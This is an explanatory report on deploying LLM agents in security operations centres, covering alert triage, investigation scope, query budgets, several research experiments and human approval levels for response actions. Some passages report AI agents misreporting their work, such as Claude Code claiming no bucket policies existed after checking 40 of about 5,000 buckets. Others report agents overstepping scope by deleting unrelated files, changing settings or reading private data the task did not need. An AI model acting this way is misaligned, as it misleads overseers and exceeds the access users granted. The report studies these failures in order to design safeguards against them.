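# Deploying LLM agents in security operations: scope limits, evidence citation and handling of incomplete data

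## How a security operations centre works and what LLM agents do there

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, investigates suspicious activity and starts the response. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay an outside company that monitors many customers. SOCs have begun to give part of this work to agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and runs tools such as log searches, reads the results and decides what to do next. Agents are hard to deploy in a SOC largely because the workload is large, nearly all of it concerns harmless activity, and the rare exceptions can do serious damage.

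### From log entry to response

According to *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026), an overview for the security training organisation SANS, every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the resulting alerts, investigates the important ones and responds to real attacks.

The data, or telemetry, come mainly from endpoint logs and network logs. Endpoint logs record activity on individual laptops and servers, such as which programs started, who logged in and which files changed. Network logs record which address contacted which other address, when, and how. An intrusion can leave plenty of traces in one and almost none in the other. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois and found that its network alerts were of little use when an attacker had stolen only a few credentials or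 sent a small number of phishing emails.

A detection rule is a stored pattern that software compares with incoming telemetry. When something matches, the software raises an alert, which typically includes the time, the addresses involved and the name of the rule. Logs and alerts go into a security information and event management system (SIEM), such as Splunk or Microsoft Sentinel, which is the central store that analysts search. Cases can also start outside the SIEM. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents said alerts from endpoint security tools trigger a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

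An attack on the Illinois centre in November 2021 shows how long detection and investigation can take. At 03:42 the attacker entered a server through a database account that had no password, and no rule matched that step. Two minutes later the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds, and the first alert appeared. By 07:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, the rules had produced 1,101 alerts. About an hour later, an outside service confirmed that one of the attacker's downloads was malicious. In late December, the team made the copy of the server that it needed for a full investigation.

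Analysts, usually organised in tiers, review alerts before the SOC responds. Tier-1 analysts do triage, making the first decision on each alert by closing it as harmless or escalating it. Tier-2 analysts, who know the network better and have access to more systems, take the escalated cases. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes tier-1 work at a university SOC where researchers took shifts as analysts. The analyst claims an alert from the queue, reads its details, looks up the reputation of the outside address, searches the SIEM for the internal machine, finds out whose machine it is and writes up the result. Each lookup requires a different tool, and the tools do not exchange data, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

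Many SOCs have playbooks for particular types of alert that list what the analyst should check, whom to inform and what to do if the attack is real. The response may include blocking an address, locking an account or disconnecting a machine from the network. Managers oversee the tiers, and security engineers maintain the detection rules.

### Why most alerts are not attacks

A true positive is an alert on a real attack, and a false positive is an alert on anything else. The 21 SOC practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) divided false positives into false alarms, where no security-related event took place, and benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly on activity that the organisation accepts. For example, a rule for outdated versions of Java correctly flags an old version that the company keeps on a server for a legacy system, but the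 analyst closes the alert because the company accepts that use.

Benign triggers are particularly hard to automate because the information needed to resolve them is often not in the alert. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager describes an LLM that kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft to anyone who has not seen the backup schedule.

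Yang and colleagues still provide the best measurement of how alerts divide among these categories. Between December 2020 and July 2022 the centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 of them, or about one in 13,000. Failed attempts, mostly scans of the network for weak points, accounted for 27%, and benign triggers for at least 49%. The researchers could not establish a cause for the remaining 24%. Three attacks produced all 1,114 alerts, and the database break-in alone produced 1,101, so even that count overstates the number of chances to catch an intruder. An automatic blocker dealt with 45% of all alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

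These proportions come from one research network that is unusually open to outside connections, and they exclude endpoint alerts. Other SOCs report very different volumes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM use in SOCs, cites figures from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day and notes that no standard benchmark exists. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey by the vendor Prophet Security, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day. The figures probably vary partly because people count different things. At the SOC described in *SherAgent* (2026), filtering reduces thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds, and an analyst then spends 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. Two hundred alerts at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours a day, or the full working time of about six people. Past cases are of limited help, since more than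 half of the alerts in a sample of 596 had never occurred before.

Analysts who spend their days closing harmless alerts start to expect alerts to be harmless. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new tool detected the malware and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it.

Fewer alerts would not solve everything, though. Yang and colleagues examined eleven successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 and found that network alerts had not revealed four of them. Account owners and other outside parties or tools detected those four. An agent that starts work only when an alert arrives would miss an attack that raises none.

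### The agent loop

Banstola and colleagues built an agent for the university SOC and published the steps it took on a real alert from 19 November 2025. A rule had matched traffic from a campus address to rt-guard.com, an outside server that the rule associated with a backdoor (software that gives an attacker hidden access). The agent took the following steps.

1. It searched Splunk for traffic between the two addresses and found some.
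2. It queried VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the server's name and none flagged its numerical address.
3. It searched Microsoft Sentinel for the internal address behind the campus's public one.
4. It looked up which device had held that internal address at the time.
5. It looked up the device's owner in the university's directory.
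6. It wrote a report with the evidence attached, concluded that the device was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

Engineers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model works out what information is still missing, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it can write the report. Lookups 3 to 5, the tedious part of the job for a person, form a chain in which each query needs a value from the previous answer. None of the five lookups searched the device's own record of running programs, so the evidence shows repeated contact with a suspect server but not what made the contact.

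SOCs automated parts of this work long before LLMs, with tools such as the blocker in Illinois and scripts that run the same lookups for every alert of a given type. The designer of such a system decides in advance what it will examine. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the limit of earlier triage systems, which do not decide what else to fetch when the evidence is insufficient. An agent can decide this, but it is less predictable because it may also skip a lookup that a script would have run every time.

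With a chat assistant, the analyst does the searching, pastes a log entry or command into the chat and asks what it means. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Singh and colleagues in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 such queries over ten months, mostly for help in interpreting low-level data and wording their findings. Thurner and colleagues add that about 31% of the queries concerned the meaning of commands. An agent chooses the evidence itself, so the analyst who reads its report may not notice that a search was never run.

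### What SOCs use LLMs for

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and recorded whether someone had put each use of LLMs into practice or only imagined it. Some of the systems were chat assistants or simpler applications rather than full agents, but agents now do the same jobs.

Many participants found LLMs very helpful for enrichment, which means gathering background facts about an address, device or file. One participant gave a model the manual for an unfamiliar wireless controller and then its log, which the participant could not have understood unaided. Using LLMs to write reports was also popular, largely because analysts dislike writing them. One engineer's SOC was still testing automated report text at the time of the interview, but the engineer later wrote that it had gone into production.

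Threat hunting means searching for signs of intrusion without waiting for an alert. LLMs mainly help by translating plain-language questions into the SIEM's query language. One security chief said that the version built into the SIEM worked well, while others found that general-purpose models often got the queries wrong. Participants were less enthusiastic about using LLMs for triage, and most wanted assistance rather than automation. However, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees was already using an LLM application for "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Investigation goes further than triage because the agent has to connect events across machines and over time. The messaging company Slack runs a service of this kind.

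The last job is response, where the agent mostly proposes actions. The university agent ends each report with a recommended action, which an analyst can keep or delete. Interview participants disagreed about whether a model should carry out such actions.

### Adoption in 2026

In a survey of 444 respondents that Crowley reports, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools in their SOCs, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The question covered all machine learning, including anomaly detectors that predate LLMs, so the 79% figure doesn't show how many SOCs run LLM agents.

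The figures that more closely reflect the use of agents come from vendors. Prophet Security's survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which Kohgadai summarises, found that 40% were running AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Strike48 surveyed 100 security leaders in 2026, and 36% said they had agents in production for at least one use. In the same survey, 84% agreed that agents should do tier-1 work and 22% were ready to automate it fully. Vendors have an interest in high numbers, and neither sample is large.

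There is less evidence on results. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a survey of roughly 200 SOCs for the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, only about 10% got excellent value from AI. Kohgadai reports that 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them, though the source has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells ready-made tools. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a multi-agent system in a telecom operator's 5G network that, by the article's own figures, cut detection and response times by 40% and human work by a factor of twelve.

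The most detailed record comes from the university SOC, where researchers handled eight tickets both by hand and with the agent in an early test. The tickets took 105 minutes in total by hand and 68 with the agent. The saving depended heavily on which run came first. The agent-assisted run took 56% less time when the researcher had already done the ticket by hand, but only 4% less when the assisted run came first. A fairer comparison uses only the first pass at each ticket, which averaged about 16 minutes for the four done by hand first and 10 for the four done with the agent first. The agent was still faster, though on very few tickets.

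In the later, larger deployment, six experienced analysts voluntarily used the agent on 108 live tickets between late April and July 2026. Banstola and colleagues found that 91% of the closing reports reused some or all of the agent's text, but only 67% kept its verdict. They estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The analysts chose which tickets to use the agent on and read its reasoning before deciding, so their agreement with it does not establish that it was right.

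### Measuring the errors

Checking whether an agent classifies alerts correctly requires alerts whose correct classification is already known. Tsegai and colleagues produced 1,247 such alerts by replaying four days of recorded logs, which included a staged attack, through a working SIEM. One of the systems they tested, AIDA, uses four cooperating agents. The rates they report for AIDA correspond to the following counts.

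| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 218 | 7 | 225 |
| Benign alerts | 12 | 1,010 | 1,022 |
| Total | 230 | 1,017 | 1,247 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were attacks: 218 of 230, or 94.8%.
- Recall is the share of attack alerts that the system escalated: 218 of 225, or 96.9%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts that it wrongly closed: 7 of 225, or 3.1%. Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%.
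- The investigation load is the share of all alerts that it sent to a human analyst: 230 of 1,247, or 18.4%.

None of these measures is enough on its own. Escalating every alert gives perfect recall but saves analysts no work, while closing every alert creates no investigation load and would still be correct for 82% of this sample. Tsegai and colleagues also ran five simpler agent designs on the same alerts, and these sent analysts only 8.5–14.0% of them. Because attacks made up 18% of the sample, a load that low guarantees missed attacks, and the five designs closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Attacks are also far rarer in a real queue than in this sample, which lowers precision sharply and makes overall accuracy nearly meaningless.

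The seven closed attacks in the table are examples of the first of the two serious errors. Analysts may never look at a closed alert again, so the intruder can continue while the ticket is marked resolved. Thurner and colleagues found that practitioners worried more about this error, and less about false positives, as they delegated more to LLMs.

The other serious error is needless disruption. The table has no cell for it, because escalating a benign alert only takes up an analyst's time. Disruption occurs when the agent, or a person who trusts its proposal, acts against something harmless by locking out an employee or disconnecting a server that the business needs. The risk depends largely on what the agent has permission to switch off. One analyst in the interviews considered delay a greater risk than wrongly locking an account, which an administrator can unlock the next day. Another thought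 automated action was too dangerous to allow.

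## Defining the investigation task and limiting the agent's queries

How often an agent wrongly closes an alert about a real attack depends partly on what the SOC asks it to find out and where it may look. An agent's scope is the set of written limits on what it may investigate, query, conclude and do. Human analysts can work from looser instructions because they know roughly how much time an alert deserves and which systems they shouldn't examine. For an agent, developers have to write these limits down and build the important ones into its tools.

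### What to put in a scope

A scope for investigating alerts should specify the alert types the agent accepts, the question it has to answer, the data sources, the time window, the hosts, the query budget, the permitted verdicts, the rule for stopping and the conditions for handing the case to a person. Permission to change systems is a separate decision, and investigating an alert needs only read access.

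The alert types should form a closed list. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes an agent that investigates alerts from Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, for a company that monitors many customers. The agent had eight specialised workflows and a generic one for everything else. Of 60 real alerts that analysts submitted in May and June 2026, 22 went to the generic workflow. The agent left 13 of those to human review, and the only analysis that an analyst rejected outright was also among the 22. Seven of the 22 concerned changes to Windows user groups, which are frequent enough to justify their own workflow. Even with a specialised workflow, the agent left 15 of 20 Microsoft Defender alerts to human review.

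The agent's task should be a question that a limited number of queries can answer. "Did any of these password guesses succeed?" requires checking one server and perhaps an hour of logs, while "Which of our storage buckets are public?" may require checking thousands of objects. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read-only access to a company's live Amazon cloud account and asked 28 questions, most of which required a complete inventory. In one task, Claude Code sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets and reported that no bucket policies existed, although 65 buckets had a policy granting read access to everyone. The sample size appeared only in the metadata attached to the answer. The researchers work for Sola Security, whose own product was the third system compared, so their overall scores should be treated with some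 caution. The claim that no bucket policies existed is still plainly wrong, and Claude Code made it while running on Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than most triage experiments have used.

The time window should be set relative to the alert's timestamp, as in the test environment of Tsegai and colleagues, because an agent may reach an alert hours after it fired. The window should also start before the alert, because an intruder may already be inside when the first rule matches, as happened in Illinois. Some investigations will need a wider window or another host. Human analysts relax the limits of a query when an investigation stalls, according to *SherAgent*. The scope can let the agent relax its limits once, up to a stated maximum, if it records its reason.

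*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) divides the budget into tool calls, tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure model use), time and risk. A budget can also count some queries more heavily than others. In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) built a triage agent for small models and limited it to ten queries, twelve decisions, 15 minutes and ten cost units per alert. Reading a login log used one unit, and a slow threat-intelligence lookup used three.

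Raising an agent's budget does not reliably improve its answers. Goldberg and colleagues cite one evaluation in which doubling the agent's spending limit raised its score on defensive tasks by less than a point, and another in which a higher cap on tool calls did not help because the agent couldn't see how many calls it had left.

The permitted verdicts need to include one for inconclusive cases. If an agent may answer only "attack" or "harmless", it has to guess when it runs out of budget. The agent of Tsegai and colleagues has to propose one of the two after five calls in a round and make a final decision after three rounds. Zane's agent can instead return "needs human review". Whatever the verdict, the agent should report why it stopped: it had enough evidence, a required source was missing, the results kept contradicting each other, or it ran out of budget. For the cloud question, a useful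 answer would have been "I checked 40 of the 5,000 buckets and found no public ones."

### Fixed steps, a menu or free investigation

The developers also have to decide how much of the investigation to leave to the model. With fixed steps, the agent works through a set list of queries, as the older scripts do. This makes tests easy to repeat and missing steps easy to spot. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) argues that uniform steps also keep early errors from spreading, but take longer (21.3 seconds in one comparison, against 14.1 for open-ended prompting with worked examples). However, the agent cannot follow a lead that nobody foresaw.

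With a menu, engineers write and test a set of queries, and the model chooses among them and fills in the values. Each query is known to run and to return a manageable amount of data, but the model cannot retrieve anything the menu doesn't cover. With free investigation, the model writes its own queries and can follow any lead in the data, but its queries may fail, return far too much data or not address the question. *SherAgent* describes a SOC system in which the model had only a broad workflow and full autonomy in carrying it out, and attributes the system's main shortcomings to the lack of structured guidance.

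Liu and Wang measured how much of this freedom a model can use. They simulated a web service whose alerts have one of eight causes, ranging from password attacks to an authorised scan, and offered ten read-only queries. A separate program, the controller, keeps a probability for each cause and updates it by Bayes' rule after every result. Before each step it computes how much a query *a* should reduce the uncertainty:

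EIG(*a*) = H(*p*) − Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · H(*p*(· | *o*, *a*))

Here *p* is the current set of probabilities, *o* is a possible result of the query, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The controller divides this expected information gain by the query's cost and runs the query with the highest ratio. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B requested the login log three times in a row. At the first step, that query had an expected gain of 0.51 bits per cost unit, compared with 1.74 for checking the source addresses. The controller checked the source addresses, the request patterns and the administration panel's settings, and found after these three queries that the panel was open to the internet without a password.

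When Liu and Wang replaced the models' query choices with random ones, Qwen2.5-7B solved 56 percentage points more cases, so its own choices were worse than chance. The larger 32B and 72B versions solved 22 and 28 points fewer. Taking the choice of queries away helps weak models and hurts stronger ones, unless a well-informed method chooses instead. The controller's ranking beat random selection on every model that reached verdicts.

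Deciding when to stop was a separate problem. Llama 3.1 8B requested another query in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when the prompt stated that none was left. Liu and Wang then let the controller end the investigation once one cause had a probability of at least 0.8 and an observation supported it. With this change, the model solved 92% of cases, up from none.

However, the controller also solved 92% without any language model. The environment was small and nearly deterministic, and its designers supplied the list of possible causes. A real SOC has no such list, and a person or a model has to read raw log lines before a program can do the arithmetic. The models also date from 2024, and the larger ones already chose queries fairly well. The evidence therefore favours letting a strong model choose some of its queries while ordinary code enforces the budget and the stopping condition. One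 reasonable way to do this is to give the model a menu of queries and occasionally let it write its own, and researchers in Norway have tested such a design.

### The Oslo experiment

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) paired an invented alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour" with logs from a public dataset of staged attacks. Each investigation covered a 30-minute window on one web server, from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it. In one window an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in, while the other contained no attack. The agent could use SQL to query a database of network events from Suricata, an intrusion detector. The login and system logs were plain text.

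The workflow had five steps:

1. A fixed overview query counted the Suricata events and alerts and listed the most frequent alert signatures, source addresses and destination addresses.
2. The Investigator model read the alert and the overview and wrote a plan. It could pick up to four predefined queries and add one SQL query of its own. It always had to include a text search of the other logs, with keywords that it chose.
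3. Ordinary code checked the plan and ran it.
4. The Summary model condensed the results into a short account with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
5. The Verdict model, working from that summary, answered "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or asked for another round. The code allowed two rounds at most.

The predefined queries ranked alert signatures, source addresses and destination addresses, listed the web paths involved in alerts, and searched alert messages for a pattern. The code validated search patterns, gave every SQL query a start and end time, inserted values as parameters instead of pasting them into the query text, and limited the result to between one and five rows. The free query had to be a single SELECT (the SQL command that reads data) on the Suricata table alone, and the code rejected words that could alter anything. The code enforces these limits whatever the model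 writes, while a model may ignore instructions in a prompt.

The five-row limit is probably too low. It is enough for a ranking of the busiest addresses, but the free query in the paper's example sorts raw events by time, so it would return only the first five events of a half-hour window.

For comparison, the researchers sent the alert and the overview straight to the Verdict model. They ran each of four models 100 times on each window, with and without the workflow. The figures are percentages of runs.

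| Window | Model | Without: malicious | Without: benign | Without: uncertain | With: malicious | With: benign | With: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 1 | 99 | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Attack | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 4 | 15 |
| Attack | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | Qwen3 30B | 0 | 35 | 65 | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| No attack | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 14 | 86 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
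| No attack | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| No attack | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| No attack | Qwen3 30B | 0 | 63 | 37 | 1 | 85 | 14 |

With the workflow, the models classified the attack as malicious in 81–100% of runs, up from 0% without it, and raised only two false alarms in 400 runs on the harmless window.

In Eilertsen and colleagues' own figures, three of the four models mostly answered "uncertain" without the workflow, although they write that all the models classified the attack as benign. The difference matters in a SOC because an uncertain alert still reaches an analyst, while a benign one gets closed. Without the workflow, GPT-5-mini would have closed no attacks, but it also wouldn't have saved anyone any work.

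With the workflow, GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but marked every harmless run uncertain, after asking for a second round in 98 of 100. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* points out that this would send every false alarm to a human reviewer. Claude 3 Haiku had the best balance, as it never labelled the attack benign and cleared 89% of the harmless runs. Gemma became less decisive on the harmless window, but its earlier score of 100% was worthless because it had labelled everything benign.

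Help Net Security attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model, but the experiment cannot establish that because the workflow also gave the models more evidence. The overview covered only Suricata data, and the most telling clue, 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, came from the text search of the other logs. The Investigator's instructions listed repeated login failures as something to look for and suggested "failure" as a keyword. A fair test of the menu would have included a model with free access to the same logs, which the experiment did not have.

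In the 100 runs, each model saw the same attack window and the same harmless window repeatedly, so the percentages measure how consistently it handles those two cases. Even a score of 100% doesn't show that a model would detect a different attack. The researchers acknowledge that they tested a single scenario with an imagined alert, and they call the system a proof of concept. They chose cheap models, and 100 runs cost less than $10. The guardrails are the most reusable part, since their value doesn't depend on which model writes the query.

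### Dividing the task among narrow agents

Another way to limit an agent is to give it a smaller job. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) splits triage among several agents. A behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert and assigns it to one or more of seven workflows. Each workflow has its own evidence agent, which queries the SOC's systems and applies a written condition for escalating. For "impossible traveller" alerts, the condition is that the two logins are more than 500 miles apart, and for new user accounts, it is that somebody granted the account elevated privileges. A reasoning agent then compares the findings and writes the report, and an orchestrator manages the hand-offs. The system escalates the alert if any workflow does.

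The evidence agents work through typed tools, which are functions with fixed names and arguments, such as one that fetches a user's record. An agent investigating a new account therefore has a narrow question and little opportunity to look into file access. However, this depends on assigning the alert to a suitable workflow. Otherwise, the agents answer the wrong question, even if they answer it well. The rule of escalating on any warning helps only if at least one of the chosen workflows suits the alert.

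Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools and the same limits on their use. On alerts that deserved escalation, CORTEX had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. It also took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45, and used nearly six times as many tokens. The gain may come from the extra computation as much as from dividing the work among several agents. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security company.

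The evaluation makes it hard to judge how well CORTEX would work as a system for closing alerts. The results table does not give recall separately, so the false-negative rate is unknown. The categories for alerts that need no action also include "undetermined", which means there was insufficient evidence. A SOC that adopts the design should send those alerts to a person.

### When an investigation outgrows the alert

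Even an agent with a clear assignment may go beyond it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scope expansion" for cases where a coding agent given a harmless request also deletes unrelated files or changes settings the user never mentioned. *OverAct* (2026) examines a version that can occur even with read-only tools, when an agent reads private data it does not need for the task. In a SOC, that data may also leave the organization. Zane's agent sent hostnames, internal addresses and file paths to an outside model provider.

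Zane's case study illustrates scope expansion in an investigation. On 6 May 2026 an administrator removed 13 accounts from Enterprise Admins, the most powerful user group in a customer's Windows network, within about two seconds. Each removal raised an alert, and no specialised workflow covered them. The agent took nine steps and nearly five minutes. It established that most of the accounts belonged to deactivated users, and it searched all of the customer's machines for the administrator's activity over 48 hours. It then sent the case to a person because it could not find out where the administrator had logged in from.

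The 48-hour search is defensible, since an attacker using a stolen administrator account might well show up on other machines. The agent's seven recommendations went further beyond triage, and included correcting the customer's procedure for departing staff and setting up regular automated reviews of privileged groups. Zane considers such observations valid but better suited to a security audit. They lengthen reports and use up budget, and he blames them in part for investigations that lasted more than eight minutes.

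Some scope expansion is visible in the query log:

- The time range exceeds the permitted window.
- The query names a host or customer that appears neither in the alert nor in an earlier result.
- The search term comes from nowhere in the evidence so far.

A program can check whether a query stays within these limits, but it cannot easily tell whether the query is relevant to the verdict. If the agent has to write down, before each query, which result would change the verdict, a reviewer can check that reasoning.

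The tools have to keep this log themselves, because in Zane's system the program that starts the agent has access only to the opening prompt and the final answer. The list of investigative steps in the report is therefore the model's own account of what it did.

A written scope in the prompt helps. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing an explicit statement of authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. But Qu and colleagues suspect that agents match the wording of such a statement instead of working out the limits of the task. If so, the statement offers little protection in situations it doesn't mention.

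The firmer remedy is for the tool to reject queries that exceed the agent's limits. Zane's prompt requires two flags on every alert query to restrict results to the right customer's data, yet the alert queries in the agent's playbook omit them. In that example the query also names a single machine, so the omission may do no harm. If the tool filled in the customer automatically, the restriction would not depend on the agent adding the flags. The same applies to time ranges, row limits and the number of queries.

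### Discoveries outside the scope

The best argument against a narrow scope also comes from the Enterprise Admins case. One of the 13 removed accounts belonged to a vulnerability scanner, a program that looks for weak points in the network. The account had held full control over the customer's Windows network, which an attacker could have exploited. An agent asked only whether the removals were legitimate might not have reported this.

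A separate field for findings outside the scope largely solves the problem. The agent writes one sentence about what it noticed, names the record and runs no further queries on it. A person can then open a new task with its own question and budget. In this case the field would have been enough, because the scanner's account appeared in the alerts and the agent didn't need a wider search to find it. Zane similarly suggests keeping such insights as a secondary objective.

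The field cannot capture evidence that the agent never retrieves. Zane's playbook for password guessing, for example, looks for successful logins only from the address that made the guesses. That query would miss an attacker who guessed a password and then logged in from another address. SOCs can look for such gaps by having an analyst, or an agent with wider limits, reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts. Any extra query that changes a verdict should be added to the agent's normal scope.

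### A scope for password guessing over SSH

SSH is the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely, and attackers constantly try lists of passwords against it. The scope below takes its main lookups and time windows from Zane's playbook and adds a search for successful logins from any address. The budget and other limits are illustrative, and a SOC would have to adjust them to its own logs.

| Point | Entry |
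|---|---|
| Alerts accepted | Wazuh rule 5712, repeated failed SSH logins. Alerts under rule 40112, a successful login after repeated failures, go straight to an analyst. |
| Question | Did anyone get into this server by guessing a password? |
| Data sources | Wazuh alerts and login events, the server's list of processes and open ports, and one threat-intelligence service. All access is read-only. |
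| Hosts | The server in the alert. The agent may also search for the guessing address on the same customer's other servers. The tool fills in the customer. |
| Time window | Failed logins: 15 minutes either side of the alert. Successful logins by the targeted accounts, from any address: 30 minutes either side. The guessing address on other servers: the preceding 24 hours. |
| Query budget | Eight queries of up to 50 rows each, and five minutes in total. If the guessing began before the window, the agent may extend the login searches once, to 24 hours, and must record why. |
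| Permitted verdicts | "Failed attempt, close"; "successful login, escalate"; "undecided, escalate". |
| Stopping rule | On finding a suspicious successful login, list the server's processes and ports and stop. Otherwise stop when all the login searches are complete or the budget is gone. |
| Handing over | A suspicious successful login, a failed query, login records that do not cover the whole window, the same address guessing passwords on other servers, or an exhausted budget. The agent reports which of these applied and which searches it did not finish. |
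| Findings outside the scope | At most three, in one sentence each, with the record that prompted them. No further queries. |

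## Deciding which response actions need human approval

The agent's scope for SSH alerts ends with a verdict on whether an attacker guessed a password. If one did, someone still has to decide whether to disconnect the server, lock the account or keep watching. Disconnecting the server or locking the account interrupts people's work.

A SOC should treat investigating and acting as separate permissions. The investigating agent keeps its read-only access and can propose an action and a target in its report. A separate, ordinary program then carries out the action, asks a person to approve it, or refuses it, according to rules the SOC set in advance.

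### Four levels of authority

For each type of action, the SOC can choose one of four levels of authority:

1. Recommend: the agent proposes an action in its report, and a person carries it out.
2. Prepare for approval: the agent fills in the exact action, target and duration, and the program runs it once a person approves.
3. Act and notify: the program acts immediately and tells an analyst. The action expires after a set time, such as two hours, unless the analyst extends it.
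4. Act alone: the program acts and records what it did. The action stays in force until someone reverses it, and analysts review only a sample.

Banstola and colleagues' university agent only recommends actions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses related terms in its interim advice of August 2026, summarised in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A human "in the loop" approves actions beforehand, and a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. When the human is "out of the loop", nobody reviews the actions.

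The right level of approval depends on how easily the SOC can undo the action, how many people it affects and how much damage an attacker could do while the action waits for approval. The entries below are examples for an ordinary office network. A hospital or a factory would need its own.

| Action | How to undo it | People affected by a mistake | Cost of delay | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
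| Block an outside address | Delete the rule | Usually few, but many if a cloud service uses the address | Low to moderate, since attackers can switch addresses | Act and notify |
| Quarantine an email | Release it | Its recipients | High until they have read it | Act alone |
| End a session | The user logs in again | One | High if an attacker has stolen the session | Act alone |
| Disable an account | Re-enable it | One, or everyone who uses a service that runs under the account | High | Act and notify for ordinary staff, approval for administrators and services |
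| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it | One | High if malicious code is running | Act and notify |
| Isolate a server | Reconnect it and repair interrupted work | Everyone who relies on it | Varies from low to extreme | Prepare for approval |

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. An administrator can reconnect a web shop's server in a minute, but the shop has still lost the orders it would have taken while offline. An alert also may not show how many people an action will affect, because an account that looks like one employee's may also run the nightly payroll job.

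Some practitioners would be stricter. ITBusinessNet's *Why "Agentic AI" in the SOC Still Needs Human Oversight* (2026) lists account suspension and endpoint isolation among the actions that an analyst must approve. Requiring approval works well if an analyst can respond within minutes at any hour, which many SOCs can't guarantee.

### Official guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval for actions such as system resets or deleting important records, where an error would have serious consequences. It recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions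 need approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) deals more directly with SOCs. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Read literally, the first recommendation covers every action in the table, since even blocking an address changes a system. The two recommendations are compatible if approving a type of action in advance counts as human approval. A SOC could then preapprove isolating any staff laptop for two hours under stated conditions, and still require a person to approve each server isolation.

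*Careful adoption* would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes most incident response. *Opportunities* is more permissive and envisages AI running several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed, with humans overseeing high-impact decisions. An organisation that wants to automate containment can find support in *Opportunities*, but only for actions whose worst outcome it can tolerate.

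### When acting is cheaper than waiting

A simple calculation helps to decide where approval is worth the delay. Let *p* be the probability that the target is under attack, *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is, and *C* the cost of needless disruption if it isn't. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is cheaper when

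*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

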